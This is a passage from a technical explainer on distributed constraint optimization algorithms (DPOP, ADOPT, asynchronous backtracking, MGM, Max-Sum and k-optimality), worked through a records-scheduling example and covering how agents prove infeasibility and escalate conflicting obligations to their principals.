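
The audit agent shares constraints with its parent, the report agent, and with the deletion agent higher in the tree, so its best day depends on both of their days. With the report on day 3, for example, it should audit on day 2 if the deletion is on day 3 or 4, and on day 1 if the deletion is on day 2. Its table therefore needs a second dimension for the deletion day, whereas four numbers would be enough if it shared constraints only with its parent.

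Such a dimension stays in every table sent up the tree until it reaches the agent that controls the variable. Here that agent is the root, which picks its best day. An agent in the middle of a tree would take the minimum over its own values for each combination of the remaining variables, then send on a table without its own variable. Two constraints that skip levels therefore add separate dimensions to the same table only where their paths overlap, and only if they lead to different higher agents. If ten agents in one branch all depend on the deletion day, that day adds only one dimension.

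### Few messages, but possibly enormous ones

For n variables, the agents send n − 1 tables up the tree, one from each agent except the root if each agent controls one variable. In the 2005 version, they then send one VALUE message for each pair of variables that share a constraint. Building the tree takes about two more messages per constraint. The number of messages therefore grows in proportion to the size of the constraint graph.

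DPOP's difficulty is the size of its tables. If each variable has d possible values and the induced width is w, the largest table has d^w entries. With four days to choose from, this table has 16 entries at width 2, about a million at width 10 and about a trillion at width 20.

DPOP can still save a lot of work when the constraints form a ring. Suppose twenty agents with four options each are arranged in a circle, and each shares a constraint only with its two neighbors. Passing the token produces a single chain with one extra constraint between the bottom and the top, so the induced width is 2. DPOP sends 18 tables of 16 entries and one of 4, or 292 numbers in total. A search down the same chain may have to examine 4²⁰ combinations, about a trillion, in the worst case.

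Part of this gap comes from the shape of the tree. If a parent and child did not have to share a constraint, the twenty agents could form a pseudotree only six levels deep, and the search would be exponential in 6 instead of 20. Petcu excludes such trees because they require messages between agents that are not neighbors. On any given pseudotree, though, the induced width never exceeds the height, so DPOP's worst-case running time is no worse than that of a tree search that stores no tables.

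### The experiments

Petcu and Faltings first compared DPOP with four improved versions of ADOPT on small sensor problems, using another team's reported results for ADOPT. The sensors stood at the corners of squares that formed corridors in the shapes of the letters L, Z, T and H. All four sensors around a square had to focus on it to observe it. DPOP needed 18 messages for the T and 30 for each of the others, while the ADOPT versions needed between about 80 and 1,900. DPOP's largest tables had only 64 entries, so its messages on these problems were also small.

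The larger test was meeting scheduling in a simulated company with a tree of departments. Each agent had one variable for every meeting it attended, and each variable had eight possible time slots. The largest problem had 200 agents, 101 meetings, 270 variables and 341 constraints. DPOP solved it with 610 messages (269 tables and 341 VALUE messages), not counting those that built the tree. The previous record for a complete distributed algorithm, set with ADOPT, was 33 agents and 12 meetings.

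The largest table in that run had six dimensions and 256k entries (8⁶). Petcu and Faltings expected most of the big tables to pass between variables of the same agent, without using the network. The company's hierarchy probably also helped, since a tree of departments tends to keep the constraint graph sparse.

Message counts alone favor an algorithm with large messages, so Petcu later measured total traffic in bytes as well. On meeting-scheduling problems with 10 to 100 agents, DPOP sent much less data than ADOPT, even though its messages were larger. Petcu attributes this to ADOPT sending many more messages and having to attach a context to them. ADOPT solved no problem with more than 20 agents within the limit of two hours or five million messages.

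Fioretto and colleagues recommend DPOP and its relatives when agents have plenty of memory and a few large messages travel faster than many small ones. That could suit language-model agents if every message requires a model call and ordinary code fills in the tables. But DPOP produces no plan until it finishes, and each parent waits for all its children. If the audit agent never replies, the report agent has nothing to send and the root can't choose a day.

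### Which sets of obligations have low width

A chain of approvals, where each step depends only on the one before, has width 1. So does a star in which fifty agents wait for the same signature and share no other rules. A hierarchy has width 1 if each agent's duties affect only its superior and its subordinates. A ring has width 2, as does the records example.

Rules that connect every agent to every other can require very large tables. If n jobs need the same machine and no two can run on the same day, every pair shares a constraint and the width is n − 1. Ten such jobs with four options each would need a table of 262,144 entries. A shared budget has the same width if the agents write it as one constraint over all their spending choices. They can often avoid this by keeping a running total, since each agent then needs to know only how much the agents before it have spent. With a budget of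 10 units, a table needs only 11 entries if the agents share no other constraints.

Nobody has surveyed the width of real networks of obligations, so the nearest evidence comes from other kinds of graph. *An Experimental Study of the Treewidth of Real-World Graph Data (Extended Version)* (Maniu, Senellart and Jog, 2019) estimated the treewidth of 25 datasets with thousands to millions of nodes. Treewidth is the lowest induced width that any ordering of a graph can achieve, so DPOP can't get below it. Treewidth was relatively low for infrastructure networks, but for social networks and most of the others it was too high for methods like DPOP. Groups of agents may be much smaller than these graphs, but the result is a reason not to assume that real networks resemble a tidy hierarchy.

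Maniu and colleagues also point out that complex networks often have a dense core surrounded by a tree-like fringe. Several versions of DPOP take advantage of this by treating the two parts differently.

### Limiting the size of the tables

Petcu and Faltings's *MB-DPOP* lets the user set a limit k on the number of dimensions of a table. Where every table fits, the agents run ordinary DPOP. Where some table would be too large, they fix the values of a few agents, do a pass with smaller tables, and repeat for every combination of the fixed values.

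With k = 1 in the records example, the audit agent's table has one dimension too many. The report agent therefore tells it to assume deletion on day 1, then day 2, and so on. Each time, the audit agent replies with four numbers, such as (∞, 5, 1, 1) for day 3. The report agent still receives all 16 numbers, but at most four at a time. The plan is still optimal, but the number of passes grows exponentially with the number of fixed agents. Five fixed agents with four options each would require 1,024 passes through their region.

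In Petcu's tests on meeting scheduling, even the version with k = 1 was about a thousand times more efficient than ADOPT on the largest problems that ADOPT could solve. BnB-ADOPT is at best ten times faster than ADOPT, so it would probably have closed only part of that gap.

A version called H-DPOP removes impossible combinations from the tables. If four servers must each run a different one of four services, a table over three of the servers has 64 entries, but only 24 are allowed. In tests on heavily constrained problems, this reduced message size by up to 99 percent. However, an agent can remove only combinations it knows to be impossible. In the records example, the audit agent could drop the seven infinite entries from its table, but not the six finite ones that break the rule z < x.

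Other versions make different tradeoffs. *PC-DPOP* (Petcu, Faltings and Mailler) assigns each dense region to a single agent, which reduces privacy by an amount that can be predicted in advance. In O-DPOP, parents request entries one at a time, starting with the lowest-cost, and stop once they can prove which choice is best. This often saves work, but not in the worst case. Approximate versions use smaller tables but don't guarantee the best plan, encrypted versions protect private costs, and another version uses payments to discourage agents from lying.

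### When obligations change

The usual model of a changing problem is the dynamic DCOP, a sequence of ordinary DCOPs that the agents solve in order without knowing what will change next. Costs may change, and variables or constraints may appear or disappear. According to *Conditional Max-Sum for Asynchronous Multiagent Decision Making* (2025), algorithms for this model commonly re-solve the problem after each change, though some start from the previous solution.

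DPOP's stored tables reduce the work this takes. Petcu and Faltings's *Superstabilizing, Fault-containing Multiagent Combinatorial Optimization* (2005) presented a self-stabilizing version, in which the agents return to the best plan after any temporary disturbance. Suppose the cost of invoicing on day 4 falls from 4 to 2. The invoice agent sends the root a new list, (0, 0, 0, 2). The root combines it with the list it already has from the report agent, gets new totals of (∞, ∞, 5, 4), and moves the deletion to day 4. The other two agents only have to look up their best replies in their existing tables, which moves the report to day 3 and the audit to day 2.

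In general, when one agent's costs change, only the tables on the path from that agent to the root need to be recomputed, and the update stops early if an agent's new table matches its old one. To make this more likely, agents can subtract a table's lowest entry from every entry before sending it, since only the differences affect the choice. For example, if every invoice day became one unit more expensive, the update would stop before reaching the root. However, the agents then no longer know the plan's total cost, so they can't use it to detect broken rules when a large finite number stands in for infinity.

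A new constraint between two branches is more disruptive because the agents have to rearrange part of the tree. For instance, if the audit and the invoice could no longer fall on the same day, their agents would have to be on one branch.

Petcu and Faltings tested repairs by changing 27 preferences at once in their problem with 200 agents. The agents reached the new optimum in 48 steps, compared with 96 for solving the original problem. The repair took exactly half as many steps as the original solution at all five problem sizes. Half is the time for one pass through the tree, so the repair figures may leave out the pass back down.

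Switching between plans can itself be dangerous. If the deletion agent moves to day 4 while the invoice agent is still on day 3, they break the rule that the invoice can't precede the deletion. A further version keeps the old plan in force until every agent has its new value, then all the agents switch at once. This requires synchronized clocks and messages that arrive on schedule. It also requires the old plan to still be valid, so it can't help when a new regulation forbids what the agents are already doing.

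Agents sometimes need to respond to a change immediately. If they also send tables down the tree, which roughly doubles the work, each agent learns the lowest total cost for the whole problem given each of its own values. The invoice agent in the original example would then know the totals (∞, ∞, 5, 6) for its four days. If day 3 became unavailable, it could move to day 4 at once and inform the others. However, every agent would then see totals that reflect everyone's costs.

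Plans also become harder to change once people rely on them. Petcu therefore adds commitment deadlines and a cost for changing a committed choice. If the firm has booked the deletion for day 3 and rebooking costs 2, the lower cost of a late invoice no longer justifies moving to day 4, which would cost 4 + 2 = 6, against 5 for staying. Other commitments can't be reversed. After an audit on day 1, the audit agent stops looking for a better day and reports only the costs that follow from day 1.

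When a problem keeps changing, solving each version optimally may not be enough. Zilberstein and Chien (2026), in *Dynamic Distributed Constraint Optimization and Metareasoning for Continual, Large-Scale Satellite Operations*, point out that a satellite gains nothing from scheduling an observation if a later plan cancels it. Similarly, scheduling an audit achieves nothing if each new plan postpones it. Zilberstein and Chien therefore count only completed observations, and they also account for earlier plans using up resources that later ones need.

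Their problem is far beyond what DPOP can handle. It has hundreds of satellites and millions of variables, the constraint graph is very dense, and the satellites don't know which others they share constraints with. Zilberstein and Chien use an algorithm that repairs only the affected parts of the schedule. It doesn't guarantee the best plan, but it came close in their simulations. After a change, the satellites replan only when the expected improvement is worth the computing and communication. In June 2026, Zilberstein and Chien wrote that NASA's FAME mission, with more than 60 spacecraft, would start using the algorithm in orbit that year.

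## Proving that no joint plan exists and choosing what to give up

When the regulator demands deletion by day 2, DPOP shows that the four agents have no valid plan. The root's totals for the four deletion days were (∞, ∞, 5, 6). The new rule adds (0, 0, ∞, ∞), so every total is now infinite. The deletion agent can tell that the invoice agent isn't the cause, because the invoice agent's list, (0, 0, 0, 4), is finite for all four days. The report agent's list, (∞, ∞, 5, 2), shows that days 1 and 2 are impossible but not which rules make them so, and without that information no principal knows which duty to reconsider.

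### How asynchronous backtracking proves infeasibility

Asynchronous backtracking proves infeasibility by collecting combinations of choices that can't work. Every agent has a fixed priority, which can be arbitrary, such as alphabetical order by name. All the agents choose values at the same time. For each constraint, the higher-priority agent announces its choice in an "ok?" message, and the lower-priority agent checks whether its own value fits.

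If no value fits, the lower agent derives a nogood, a combination of choices that no valid plan contains. It sends the nogood to the lowest-priority agent whose choice appears in it. That agent records the nogood as a new constraint and looks for another value. Some of the choices may have changed by the time the message arrives, so the receiver acts on the nogood only if it matches the choices the receiver currently knows about. If a nogood includes the choice of an agent that shares no constraint with the receiver, the receiver asks that agent to send its choices from then on.

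Suppose the order of priority is deletion, report, audit, invoice, and every agent starts on day 1. With the new deadline, the search could go like this:

| Agent | What it finds | Nogood |
|---|---|---|
| Report | No day comes before a deletion on day 1 | {x = 1}, sent to the deletion agent |
| Audit | The deletion has moved to day 2, but no day comes before a report on day 1 | {z = 1}, sent to the report agent |
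| Report | The audit agent has ruled out day 1, and no other day comes before a deletion on day 2 | {x = 2}, sent to the deletion agent |
| Deletion | Nogoods rule out days 1 and 2, and the deadline rules out days 3 and 4 | { } |

A nogood is a set of choices that no valid plan contains in full. The last nogood is the empty set, which every plan contains, so no plan is valid. Each nogood follows from the constraints and earlier nogoods, so the table is a proof of this.

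Yokoo and colleagues also proved that the agents can't cycle forever. The highest-priority agent receives only nogoods and has finitely many values. Either it reaches a value that no other agent objects to and stays there, or it runs out of values and derives the empty nogood. Once it has settled, the same argument applies to the next agent down. That agent can't run out of values, because it would then send a nogood that makes an agent above it change a settled value.

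The audit agent could also have sent {z = 1, x = 2}, which is everything it knew at the time. This takes no extra computation, but it excludes a report on day 1 only when the deletion is on day 2, whereas {z = 1} excludes it in every case. *The Effect of Nogood Learning in Distributed Constraint Satisfaction* (Hirayama and Yokoo, 2000) presented a method for deriving effective nogoods efficiently.

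In the worst case the search takes exponential time, although each agent needs to store no more nogoods than it has values. A bad choice by a high-priority agent takes especially long to undo, because the agents below it have to search exhaustively before it changes its value. Yokoo and colleagues therefore developed asynchronous weak-commitment search, in which an agent that gets stuck raises its own priority above its neighbors'. It solved large problems that the original could not solve, but it is guaranteed to prove infeasibility only if the agents keep every nogood, and the number of nogoods can grow exponentially. When the agents kept only the ten most recent, they still solved all the example problems. In theory, though, agents that forget nogoods can rediscover the same ones forever and never reach the empty nogood.

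### Finding the rules that conflict

The empty nogood proves that the agents can't meet all their obligations, but it contains no choices or rules, so the principals can't tell from it what to give up. They need a minimal conflict set, which is a set of constraints that the agents can't all meet but could if any one constraint were removed. In this example, the set is {y < z, z < x, x ≤ 2}. People can check it in their heads. If the deletion happens by day 2, the report must happen on day 1, so the audit would have to happen before day 1.

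Checking the rules in pairs would not reveal this conflict, because the agents can satisfy any two of them. They can meet both ordering rules by deleting on day 3. They can meet the deadline and report before deleting if they report on day 1 and delete on day 2. They can meet the deadline and audit before reporting if they audit on day 1, then report and delete on day 2. No single agent knows all three rules, either. The report agent knows both ordering rules but not the deadline, and the deletion agent knows the deadline but not that the audit must precede the report. These two agents could find the conflict by pooling their rules, but neither has a particular reason to choose the other as a partner.

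If one program has all the rules, it can find a minimal conflict set by leaving out one rule at a time. If the remaining rules still conflict, it discards the rule it left out. Otherwise, it puts the rule back. In the example, it makes five checks, discarding w ≥ x and y < x and keeping the other three rules. *Explanation in Constraint Satisfaction* (Gupta, Genc and O'Sullivan, 2021) describes a faster approach called QuickXplain, which divides the rules into groups and can discard many irrelevant ones in a single check. It scales well on complex real problems, although its worst case is no better. Each check requires solving a constraint satisfaction problem, which can take exponential time. Finding the smallest conflict set is harder still, and a problem can have exponentially many minimal conflict sets.

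Agents that can't pool their rules can use the same method by solving the whole problem again with one rule switched off, but every check requires a full distributed search. Recording the reasons during the original search takes less work. In *ADOPT-ing*, a nogood can have the form [R, c, N], meaning that the constraints in R cost at least c if the agents make the choices in N. The audit agent's message becomes [{y < z}, ∞, {z = 1}]. The report agent adds its own rule and sends [{y < z, z < x}, ∞, {x = 2}]. The deletion agent adds the deadline and gets [{y < z, z < x, x ≤ 2}, ∞, { }], whose constraints are exactly the minimal conflict set.

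That result depends partly on luck. The audit agent could also have objected to a deletion on day 1, citing the rule y < x. If the deletion agent had used that objection instead of the report agent's, its final list would have included y < x, which plays no part in the conflict. The agents would then have to test the four listed rules one by one, which is still less work than testing every rule in a large problem.

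Removing one conflict may also leave another. Suppose a client insists on an invoice by day 2 (w ≤ 2). This creates another minimal conflict set, {y < z, z < x, w ≥ x, w ≤ 2}. If the agents report only the original conflict and the regulator waives the deletion deadline, they still have no valid plan. Gupta and colleagues explain that a repair has to remove at least one rule from every minimal conflict set, so the removed rules form a "hitting set". Waiving either y < z or z < x would be enough here, because each rule belongs to both conflicts.

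### Proved infeasible, not solved in time, or no reply

Agents should ask a principal to give up an obligation only after they have proved a conflict. A search that runs out of time hasn't proved one. If someone had stopped ADOPT on the original records problem after it tried days 1 and 2, the root would have had a lower bound of 0, an upper bound of ∞ and no valid plan, although five existed. A principal who took this for a conflict might have waived an obligation that the agents could have met.

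Even small groups of agents could realistically run out of time. Hirayama and Yokoo (1997), in *Distributed Partial Constraint Satisfaction Problem*, measured how long synchronous branch and bound took to find the best compromise in random problems chosen to be hard, with ten agents that each had ten options. When 40 percent of the pairs of agents shared a constraint and each constraint forbade 80 percent of the combinations, the median was 3,500 cycles. When every pair shared a constraint that forbade 90 percent, the median was about 21.8 million. If each cycle took one second, perhaps for a call to a language model, the easier problems would take about an hour and the harder ones more than eight months. If time runs out, the agents can ask for more time or offer the best valid plan they have found, along with their bound on how much better another plan could be.

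In asynchronous backtracking, a missing reply is dangerous because agents treat silence as consent. Suppose the audit agent crashes before it can object to a report on day 1. The report agent stays on day 1 and the deletion agent on day 2, because they receive no message that contradicts this plan. A separate procedure detects when the search has finished, and it would catch the error only if it required an answer from every agent.

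Waiting longer also doesn't show whether a silent agent is slow or has stopped. The standard assumption is that every message arrives eventually, but Hirayama and Yokoo note that agents don't know an upper limit on the delay. An agent can set a time limit and treat silence after that as a failure, but this is a guess. The sensible response is to contact whoever runs the silent agent, since waiving a deadline won't help if the audit agent is offline.

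### Ways to relax a problem

Hirayama and Yokoo's 1997 paper defined compromise in general terms. Each agent has relaxed versions of its own problem and a measure of how far each version is from the original. A global function combines these distances, and the agents look for a set of versions, one per agent, that can be solved together with the lowest combined distance. The paper concentrates on the case where an agent's distance is the number of its constraints that the plan breaks, and the agents minimize the number of broken constraints for the worst-off agent. Hirayama and Yokoo preferred this to minimizing the total, which could concentrate the violations on a few agents.

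When the constraints are duties, this kind of equality can allow needless violations. In the records example with the new deadline, breaking any single rule in the conflict set leaves the worst-off agent with one broken rule. Suppose the agents instead audit, report and invoice on day 1 and delete on day 2. This breaks two rules, because the audit no longer comes before the report, and the invoice comes before the deletion. Each of the four agents has one broken rule, so the measure rates this plan as highly as the others, even though breaking the invoice rule achieves nothing.

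Counting broken constraints also gives a legal deadline the same weight as a minor preference. Hirayama and Yokoo (2000), in *An Approach to Over-constrained Distributed Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, gave each constraint an importance value and had the agents minimize the importance of the most important constraint they broke. The agents can start with every constraint and remove one level at a time, starting with the least important, until a solution exists. They must then discard any nogood that depended on a removed constraint. Alternatively, they can start with only the most important constraints and add the others level by level, which keeps all their nogoods valid.

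Suppose y < z and w ≥ x have importance 1, the other ordering rules have importance 2, and the regulator's deadline has importance 3. Removing both rules of importance 1 makes the problem solvable, but one of them, the invoice rule w ≥ x, wasn't part of the conflict. The agents can avoid this by going through the rules from most to least important and keeping each one that is compatible with those already kept. Gupta and colleagues call the result a lexicographically preferred relaxation, which here drops only y < z.

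This requires a single ranking of all the principals' obligations. The invoice agent's principal can rank its own duties but has no authority to place them above or below the regulator's. If nobody has that authority, the agents can list the possible relaxations but can't choose among them.

Agents can often loosen a rule instead of dropping it. Eifler, Frank and Hoffmann (2022), in *Explaining Soft-Goal Conflicts through Constraint Relaxations*, explain a conflict by finding the smallest change that would remove it, such as moving a deadline one hour later. If the agents drop z < x, their best plan costs 4 whether the report goes out on day 2, 3 or 4. They might pick day 4, two days after deleting the records that the report agent needs for checking. Loosening the rule to z ≤ x also gives a cost of 4, but it keeps the report on day 2, the day of the deletion.

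### When a duty has a price

One shortcut is to give every obligation a large finite penalty, like the numbers that stand in for infinity in ADOPT, and let the optimizer find the plan that minimizes the total objective. When the obligations are compatible, this works if breaking one can never lower the rest of the objective by more than the penalty.

In a distributed problem, no agent knows how much breaking a rule could save unless the agents add up their cost ranges, and the possible saving can grow as more agents join. Suppose the penalty for breaking a rule is 1,000 and breaking it saves each agent 30. The optimizer keeps the rule with thirty agents, who would save 900 in total, but breaks it with forty, who would save 1,200. Rachmut, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems*, use 10,000 in place of infinity, which is safe only if the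 ordinary costs can't add up to that much.

If the obligations conflict, the sizes of the penalties affect whose obligation the agents break, even if the penalties are large enough and the person who chose them only meant "never do this". With a penalty of 11 for each rule, breaking either y < z or z < x gives a total of 15 and missing the deadline gives 16, so the agents keep the deadline because of a one-unit difference in ordinary costs. If the penalty for breaking an ordering rule were 13 instead, those plans would total 17 and the agents would miss the deadline.

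If breaking an obligation has infinite cost, agents can't break it to lower their costs elsewhere. When they can't meet all such obligations together, they report that no valid plan exists, and the principals decide what to give up. Finite penalties make sense where a principal has set a price for breaking an obligation, as when a contract gives a supplier the right to deliver late for a fee, but not for duties that an agent has no authority to break.

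### Duties that arise when another is broken

Some obligations apply only after someone breaks another one. These are contrary-to-duty obligations in deontic logic, the formal study of obligation and permission. In Governatori's privacy act, for example, a company that collects personal data without a court order has to destroy it unread. Suppose a firm that misses the deletion deadline must notify the regulator by day 2, and the notice costs 2.

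The notification rule is easy to write as a table, with an infinite cost for deleting after day 2 without sending a notice. The original deadline is harder to represent. If missing it also has an infinite cost, every late plan totals ∞ with or without the notice, so the agents have no reason to prefer a plan that includes one. If the agents remove the deadline from the problem, they can no longer tell whether the regulator has waived it or the firm is about to break it. The best plan costs 5 if the deadline is waived, and no notice is due, but if the firm breaks the deadline it must send the notice, which raises the cost to 7 and does not undo the breach.

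A finite cost for missing the deadline makes the notice relevant, but if that cost is too low, the optimal plan may be to send the notice even when the agents could meet the deadline. Suppose the principals have already agreed that the report may follow the deletion. The agents can now meet the deadline at a cost of 4. They could also audit on day 2, do everything else on day 3 and send the notice, which costs 1 for storage and 2 for the notice, plus the cost assigned to missing the deadline. The optimizer is sure to choose the plan that meets the deadline only if that assigned cost is more than 1.

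The agents can avoid this by solving the problem in stages. They first look for a plan that meets every original duty. They consider breaking a duty only if they prove that no such plan exists and the principals refuse to waive anything, and the new plan must then meet the obligations that follow from the breach. Someone with the authority to accept the breach still has to choose which duty to break. The notice is due by day 2, so an agent that discovers on day 3 that it has missed the deadline has already broken both rules.

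### What an escalation message should contain

Escalation means handing a decision to a principal and explaining why the agents can't settle it themselves. The agents should first say whether they have proved a conflict, run out of time or failed to get a reply. For a proved conflict, they should list the rules involved, so that principals can check the reasoning and see whether an agent has misread a duty. They should also name who can change each rule, since their own principals can't waive a regulator's deadline. If there are several conflicts, the agents should offer combinations of changes that resolve all of them.

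Each option also needs a price, meaning the lowest total cost the agents can achieve if the principals agree to it. For the records example, the options are:

| Change | Who must agree | Audit, report, deletion, invoice | Cost | Answer needed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit and report on the same day | Whoever set the audit-before-report rule | Days 1, 1, 2, 2 | 4 | Day 1 |
| Report on the day of the deletion | Whoever set the report-before-deletion rule | Days 1, 2, 2, 2 | 4 | Day 2 |
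| Deletion one day late | The regulator | Days 1, 2, 3, 3 | 5 | Day 2 |

DPOP's stored tables let the agents find these costs with fairly little computation. The root already has the cost of a deletion on day 3, which is 5. To find the cost of a report on the day of the deletion, the report agent only has to recheck entries it had excluded. The audit agent's table gives 4 for z = 2 and x = 2, and the invoice agent adds nothing. The audit agent has to compute a new table only to find the cost of an audit on the same day as the report.

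The costs of 4 and 5 measure how much each option would add to the other costs, but they leave out the harm that each rule exists to prevent. For example, a report that goes out on the same day as the audit may contain errors, and no cost function in the example accounts for them. The costs therefore don't show that changing an ordering rule is better than extending the deadline, and the principals have to judge the omitted harm themselves.

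Research on explaining DCOPs to people is recent. Rachmut and colleagues start with a plan the agents have found and a question about why it leaves out certain other choices. The answer lists constraints and costs that show why the alternative is no better. In the original records problem, if the audit agent's principal asked why the audit can't be on day 2, a short answer would be that the late invoice costs more than the later audit saves. In a study with 130 people, participants preferred shorter explanations. This supports reporting a minimal conflict set instead of every rule the agents considered. But the study concerned plans that already existed, so it doesn't show whether reporting a conflict set helps people decide which duty to waive.

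In *Human-Understandable Explanations of Infeasibility for Resource-Constrained Scheduling Problems*, Lauffer and Topcu (2019) explain why schedules with several agents are infeasible. They list minimal conflict sets and the largest sets of constraints that can hold at the same time, and use both to produce short descriptions of the problem. The largest compatible sets show a principal what the agents can still achieve.

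A good message also distinguishes the settled parts of the plan from the undecided ones. All three plans in the table put the audit on day 1, so the audit agent can start while the principals consider the rest. The principals also need to say in advance what should happen if nobody answers by the end of day 2. Keeping the records another day would break the regulator's rule, but deleting them before the report agent has checked its figures can't be undone.

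## Local search and other methods that may miss the best plan

ADOPT and DPOP can find the best plan for any DCOP, but no known algorithm does so quickly on every problem. Modi and colleagues tested ADOPT on graph-coloring problems, in which the lowest cost is 0 exactly when three colors are enough to give all neighbors different colors. Deciding whether three colors are enough is NP-complete. DCOPs are therefore NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every DCOP would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

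For large or dense problems, researchers mostly use incomplete algorithms, which produce a plan quickly but may miss the best one. Many of these are forms of local search, in which each agent starts with a choice and keeps changing it as long as doing so lowers the costs it can see.

### MGM

In MGM (Maximum Gain Message), each agent starts by picking a random value and sending it to its neighbors in the constraint graph. In each round, every agent works out how much it could lower its own costs by changing its value while its neighbors keep theirs, and sends them this number, called its gain. An agent changes its value only if its gain is larger than every neighbor's, with ties settled by a fixed order. Two neighbors therefore never change values at once, so the gains are accurate and the total cost never rises. The search ends when no agent has a positive gain.

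Suppose the four agents in the records example apply a penalty of 11 for each broken rule, as in the ADOPT section. The table shows how MGM proceeds from two starting plans that differ only in the invoice day. Each plan is written as four days, in the order audit, report, deletion, invoice.

| Starting plan | Cost | Audit's gain | Report's gain | Deletion's gain | Invoice's gain | Next plan | Cost |
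|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2,3,3,4) | 16 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 4 | (2,3,4,4) | 6 |
| (2,3,3,1) | 23 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 11 | (2,3,3,3) | 12 |

Both searches stop after one move. When the invoice is initially on day 4, the deletion agent moves and the search ends at the second-best plan. When the invoice is initially on day 1, the invoice agent moves, but the final plan still has the report on the same day as the deletion. No agent can fix this alone, because moving the deletion later would put it after the invoice, and moving the report earlier would mean it no longer follows the audit.

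### DSA and Max-Sum

DSA (Distributed Stochastic Algorithm) leaves out the exchange of gains. An agent that could improve its position changes its value with some probability, whatever its neighbors are doing. From (2,3,3,4), the deletion agent would do better on day 4 and the invoice agent on day 3. If both move, the invoice precedes the deletion, and both would do better moving back. Agents that always took their best option would swap places forever, but with random moves one of them will eventually move alone.

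Some versions of DSA also let an agent move when its cost would stay the same. This can help the search escape (2,3,3,3). The report agent can move to day 2, which breaks one rule instead of another, and the audit agent can then move to day 1, giving the best plan at a cost of 5. Such moves don't help at (2,3,4,4), where any change by a single agent raises the cost.

More exploratory versions of local search sometimes accept a worse value. The agents may then pass through a good plan and leave it, and none of them can tell how good it was, because each knows only its own costs. *Communication-Aware Local Search for Distributed Constraint Optimization* (Rachmut, Zivan and Yeoh, 2022) describes an earlier remedy in which agents add up their costs along a tree and the root tells them which round produced the best plan. Even so, *GDBA Revisited* (Deng, Wang and An, 2025) reports that local search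 "often converges to poor local optima" and that GDBA, an existing set of rules for escaping them, brought only marginal benefits on problems with general costs.

Max-Sum passes tables between agents, as DPOP does, but doesn't need a pseudotree. It gives each constraint a node, and messages pass between variables and constraints in both directions. A message from a constraint to a variable lists, for each value of that variable, the lowest possible sum of the constraint's cost and the costs in the messages from its other variables. A variable's message to a constraint is the sum of the messages it has received from its other constraints. In the records example, every message would contain only four numbers.

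If the graph has no cycles, the agents find the best plan. In a cycle, messages can carry a cost back to the agent it came from, which then counts it again, and the messages may never stop changing. The audit, report and deletion agents form a cycle.

A version called Bounded Max-Sum removes constraints until no cycle remains. The agents could ignore the storage cost and the rule that the audit precedes the deletion, which the other two ordering rules already imply. The best plan for what remains is (1,2,3,3), which costs 3. Storage can't cost less than 0, so no valid plan can cost less than 3 in the original problem. With storage included, this plan costs 5, so the agents know it is within 2 of the optimum. But if they had removed a hard constraint that the others didn't imply, the plan might have broken it.

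### k-optimality

The plan (2,3,4,4) is hard to leave because no group of one, two or three agents can improve it, although all four can by moving together. If the audit moves to day 1, the cost rises from 6 to 10. If the report also moves, to day 2, the cost stays at 10, and moving the deletion to day 3 as well reduces it only to 9. Once the invoice also moves to day 3, the cost falls to 5.

A joint plan is k-optimal if no group of k or fewer agents can improve it by changing their own choices. So (2,3,4,4) is 3-optimal but not 4-optimal. MGM stops at 1-optimal plans, and agents that negotiate in conversation, each adjusting its own part, may get stuck in a similar way.

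An extension called MGM-2 lets neighbors form pairs and stops only at 2-optimal plans. From (2,3,3,3), two pairs could improve the plan. The audit and report agents could each move a day earlier, which gives the best plan, or the deletion and invoice agents could each move a day later, which leads to (2,3,4,4). If both pairs form, the audit and report agents move because they gain 7 instead of 6. But agents choose partners at random, so the other pair may form alone and leave the group stuck at a cost of 6. MGM-2 also needs five exchanges of messages per step instead of two.

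Pearce and Tambe (2007), in *Quality Guarantees on K-Optimal Solutions for Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems*, proved the first limits on how bad a k-optimal plan can be. Their guarantees concern problems where agents maximize a total reward and no reward is negative. With n agents and at most m variables in any constraint, the reward of a k-optimal plan is at least this fraction of the best possible reward:

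C(n − m, k − m) / [C(n, k) − C(n − m, k)]

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If every constraint links two agents, the fraction simplifies to

(k − 1) / (2n − k − 1)

For five agents and k = 3, the guaranteed fraction of the best reward is 2/6, or one third. Bowring, Pearce and colleagues (2008) work through this case in *On K-optimal Distributed Constraint Optimization Algorithms*. Suppose a 3-optimal plan has reward R and the best plan has reward R*. There are ten ways to pick three agents and switch them to their choices in the best plan, and none of the ten resulting plans can have a reward above R. For any one constraint, both agents have switched in three of the ten plans, so it gives its reward from the best plan. In one plan neither has switched, so it gives its old reward. In the other six, only one has switched, and the reward is at least 0. Adding up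 the rewards from all constraints across the ten plans gives 10R ≥ 3R* + R, so R ≥ R*/3.

The guarantee holds whatever the rewards are, but it weakens as the group grows. With twenty agents and k = 5, it is about 12 percent. If the smallest reward on every constraint is known to be at least half the largest, the six mixed cases also contribute to the bound, and Bowring and colleagues raise it for five agents from one third to two thirds.

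Guaranteeing a fraction of the best reward puts a much weaker limit on cost. Suppose five agents have ten constraints, each costing between 0 and 100, and the reward for each constraint is 100 minus its cost. If the best plan costs 50, its reward is 950. A 3-optimal plan must have a reward of at least 317, so it could cost as much as 683, nearly fourteen times the minimum.

Hard constraints undermine the proof. In the six mixed cases, one agent has switched and its neighbor hasn't, and a hard constraint may forbid that combination. The reward is then minus infinity instead of at least 0, so the sum no longer gives a useful bound. A k-optimal plan may even violate a hard constraint in a way that no group of k agents can repair.

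Bowring and colleagues recover a guarantee by assuming that a valid plan exists and that chains of hard constraints never connect more than k agents, so a group of k can always repair a broken hard constraint. Suppose one of n agents shares a constraint with each of the others, who share none among themselves. If h of these constraints are hard, the guaranteed fraction is (k − h − 1)/(n − h − 1). For n = 6 and k = 4, it is 1/2 with one hard constraint, 1/3 with two and 0 with three. In the records example, hard constraints connect all four agents, so these results give no guarantee for groups of three or fewer. Long chains of "before" and "after" obligations have the same problem.

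Bowring and colleagues also built versions of MGM that never break a budget. Each agent starts with a dummy choice that uses no resources, and it can block some of its neighbors' moves if together they would exceed its budget. In simulations with 1,000 agents, the algorithms took an average of 30 cycles in one setting when agents only moved alone, and 483 when pairs could also move together. Complete algorithms had needed thousands of cycles for 20 to 30 agents. This approach suits spending limits, which an agent can respect by doing nothing, but not duties that require action, such as filing a report.

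### Region optimality

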